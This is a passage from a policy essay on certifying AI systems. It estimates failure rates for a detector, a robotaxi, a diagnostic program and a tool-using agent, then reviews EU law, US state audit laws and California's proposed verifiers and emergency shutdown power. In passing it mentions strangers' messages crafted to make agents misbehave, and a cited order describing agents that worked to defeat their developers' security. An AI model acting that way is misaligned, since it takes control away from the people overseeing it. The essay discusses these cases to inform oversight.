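The result is different if the same kind of detector has to stop a reversing truck when a worker is behind it. Suppose 1,000 sites use it and this happens once a day on each. At one miss in 1,000, the detectors would miss about one worker a day. If each site also has a person who guides the trucks and sees 99 per cent of the workers the detector misses, both will miss a worker about once in 100 days, assuming dust doesn't hide the worker from both. For this use, certification can only supplement other protection, such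 as a radar that stops the truck for any object close behind it. A certificate should therefore name the use, because a buyer could otherwise rely on a detector for safety when it was approved for billing.

### A robotaxi

A robotaxi company can state the streets, speeds and weather in which its cars will drive, so the scenario is mostly definable. The failure rate is much harder. Waymo's fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, or 26 million a year. If society accepts ten serious crashes a year and nobody in the car can intervene, the limit is one in 2.6 million trips. A remote assistant can help a car that is stuck but can't react to a child who runs into the road.

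Demonstrating this rate takes about 7.8 million trips without a serious crash. A fleet of Waymo's size would make that many in 16 weeks, but a new company with 100 cars each making 20 trips a day would need almost 11 years. Either way, the evidence would come too late for the first approval.

Certification can therefore only supplement design evidence for a robotaxi. An authority can have an outside laboratory test the sensors and brakes on a track, check proofs about any guard, and audit how the company decides that an update is safe. It can then approve a few streets at first and add more as the record grows. For updates, a certifier could replay recent sensor recordings that the company hasn't used for training, to check whether the new version still recognises what the old one did. This would be a weaker test of driving decisions, because recorded traffic doesn't react when the car does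 something different.

Waymo's record on serious injuries is strong evidence for letting its current service continue, but much weaker evidence for letting it operate in a city with long, snowy winters or for allowing another company's cars.

### A diagnostic assistant

The chest X-ray program, by contrast, has a domain that a certifier can describe and sample. For common conditions, hospitals can supply the few thousand images of diseased patients that the test requires, and the maker can leave the program unchanged until the certificate expires.

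A missed tumour can kill, so the harm is not fully reversible, but monitoring can limit how many patients one fault affects. Suppose a hospital's program clears 500 images a day and radiologists reread a random 5 per cent. If a new X-ray machine makes the program miss disease in 1 per cent of the images it clears, the radiologists will reread the first such image after four days on average, assuming they notice the disease. By then the program will have wrongly cleared about 20 patients. The hospital can recall everyone examined on that machine, and for most of the patients whose disease was missed, a delay of a few days will matter little.

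Under these conditions, certification can substitute for an account of how the network recognises disease, except when the disease is rare. If a disease affects one patient in 50,000, the certifier would need images from about 150 million patients to find 3,000 cases. The certificate should therefore restrict the program to patients whose symptoms and history don't suggest such a disease, and a radiologist should read the other patients' images.

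Many diagnostic assistants only advise a doctor, who therefore has more room to intervene. The certifier then has to test the two together, because a test of the program alone would not show how many of its errors the doctor catches. If the program misses 5 per cent of tumours and the doctor catches 80 per cent of those, together they miss 1 per cent. If the doctor comes to rely on the program and catches only 40 per cent, they miss 3 per cent.

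An assistant that discusses symptoms in free conversation is harder to certify because patients describe the same pain in many ways and may keep asking until they hear something reassuring. If the developer also updates the assistant's model every few months, a certificate can supplement a doctor's supervision but not replace it.

### A general-purpose agent with tools

The least suitable candidate is an agent that can read a company's files, send messages and make payments. Its users can ask for anything, so nobody can describe the domain. It also reads messages from strangers, some of whom may have written them to make it misbehave. Suppose 10,000 employees use the agent and it takes 200 actions a day for each of them. If it fails in one action in 10,000, it will take 200 wrong actions a day. Badly worded drafts would do little harm, but a deleted database or a payment to a criminal would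 be much more serious.

The company can improve the answers by limiting the agent's actions with rules that engineers can verify. It can keep backups that the agent can't reach, hold every payment for 24 hours and allow messages only to people inside the company. A certifier could then test one remaining task, such as arranging internal meetings, on a random sample of real requests.

Asking a person to approve each action is less dependable, because someone who has approved 200 harmless actions may not read the next one. The company can measure this by planting a request to pay a fake supplier and counting how many employees approve it.

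Without such limits, the company should not use the agent for work in which a mistake could do serious and permanent harm. This could mean giving up useful work, so the company should revisit the decision when the evidence improves.

Restricting how customers use a model doesn't address harm that arises during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. For the most capable models, outsiders have to check the safety case, the training records and the containment before and during training. Their approval adds to the developer's evidence but can't replace it, because that evidence is what they check.

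### What European law requires

For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as sorting job applications or judging whether someone can repay a loan, the EU's AI Act has providers check their own systems against the requirements and declare that they comply. But a system that identifies people by their faces or other physical features needs an outside assessment if the provider hasn't fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. Notified bodies carry out these assessments. They are mostly private organisations, such as the TÜV companies, and national authorities designate and supervise them.

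If a product already needs a notified body's approval under other EU rules, as most diagnostic software does, the same assessment also covers the Act's requirements. A 2026 postponement moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The X-ray program already needs approval as a medical device.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes that the provider of a continuously learning system planned and documented at the first assessment. Without such a modification, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for the high-risk uses the Act lists and five for products. That may suit a locked X-ray program with good monitoring, but it is far too long for a product whose users, tools or instructions change every month.

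Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against attacks and reduce serious risks, but they don't need an outside body's approval before release. Among the four systems, EU law therefore requires the strongest outside approval for the robotaxi, under separate vehicle rules, and for the X-ray program. It requires much less for the agent, although the agent does worst on the five questions. The difference comes largely from the approval systems that medicine and transport already had.

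### American state laws

Illinois goes further for frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the act requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors review each major release and serious incident, because a company can replace its leading model several times in a year. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Illinois law with those of California and New York, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

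California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. Acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, while waiting could expose people to serious risks. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and has government bodies verify their claims. This should produce better evidence for later rules, though the government can verify claims only if it has enough access and staff.

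Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws on 9 September 2026, both regulating auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law from January 2029. The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary higher tier, called independent verification organisations, for auditors who show the state that they can assess the risks of AI. SB 813 states that it doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit before developing or deploying AI, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

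An early version of SB 813 came close to letting certification substitute for other evidence in court. Private organisations designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. In the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This rule is safer because a court can give more weight to a good audit of a narrow product than to a superficial audit of an agent.

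The laws only partly address the evaluator's independence. An independent verification organisation can take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That leaves auditors with the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. According to Mondaq, audit firms also can't assign someone to an audit who was responsible for the matter under audit while at the company within the previous 12 months.

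SB 813 also requires the state to accept existing audits whose requirements are substantially similar. According to Mondaq, this could include audits under ISO/IEC 42001, which would save money but wouldn't test the product itself.

As enacted, SB 813 has a state agency set criteria for auditors and identify standards with working groups, but it does not require the state to set a pass mark for AI systems. Two approved auditors could therefore still apply different thresholds to similar systems. The California State Assembly describes an earlier draft in which a commission would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced ones based on emerging best practice.

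### The accord and California's next proposals

Federal commitments were voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord might lead to useful audits, but nobody can enforce it in court, and a company could choose a lenient auditor or narrow the audit's scope without breaking any law.

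California began moving towards compulsory checks in the same month. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons, and agents that worked to defeat their developers' security. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the order brought forward two deadlines, to 1 May 2027 for the criteria for verification organisations and to 1 December 2027 for the main work on the auditor register. The order also asked for recommendations on stationing verifiers inside frontier companies and on requiring an emergency "kill switch".

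The recommendations were released in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) adds that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. These verifiers would examine both the design evidence and the finished product, as the five questions suggest for general-purpose agents.

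The recommendations also include considering whether the state should assign evaluators itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the companies.

Evaluators may also depend on developers for tools. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI for a model from the same family as the attackers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a whole basic audit costs roughly that much. A state that assigns evaluators would therefore also have to ensure they can afford to run their own analysis.

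Under the proposed shutdown power, officials could stop a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. These measures could limit the harm from a model that a certifier had wrongly approved, but they wouldn't make that harm reversible, because stopping a model on its developer's computers doesn't undo a payment or recover a stolen copy.

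None of this was law in early December 2026. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to follow through. Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk than an override by Congress. The state would also need enough qualified verifiers, and its criteria for choosing them weren't due until May.
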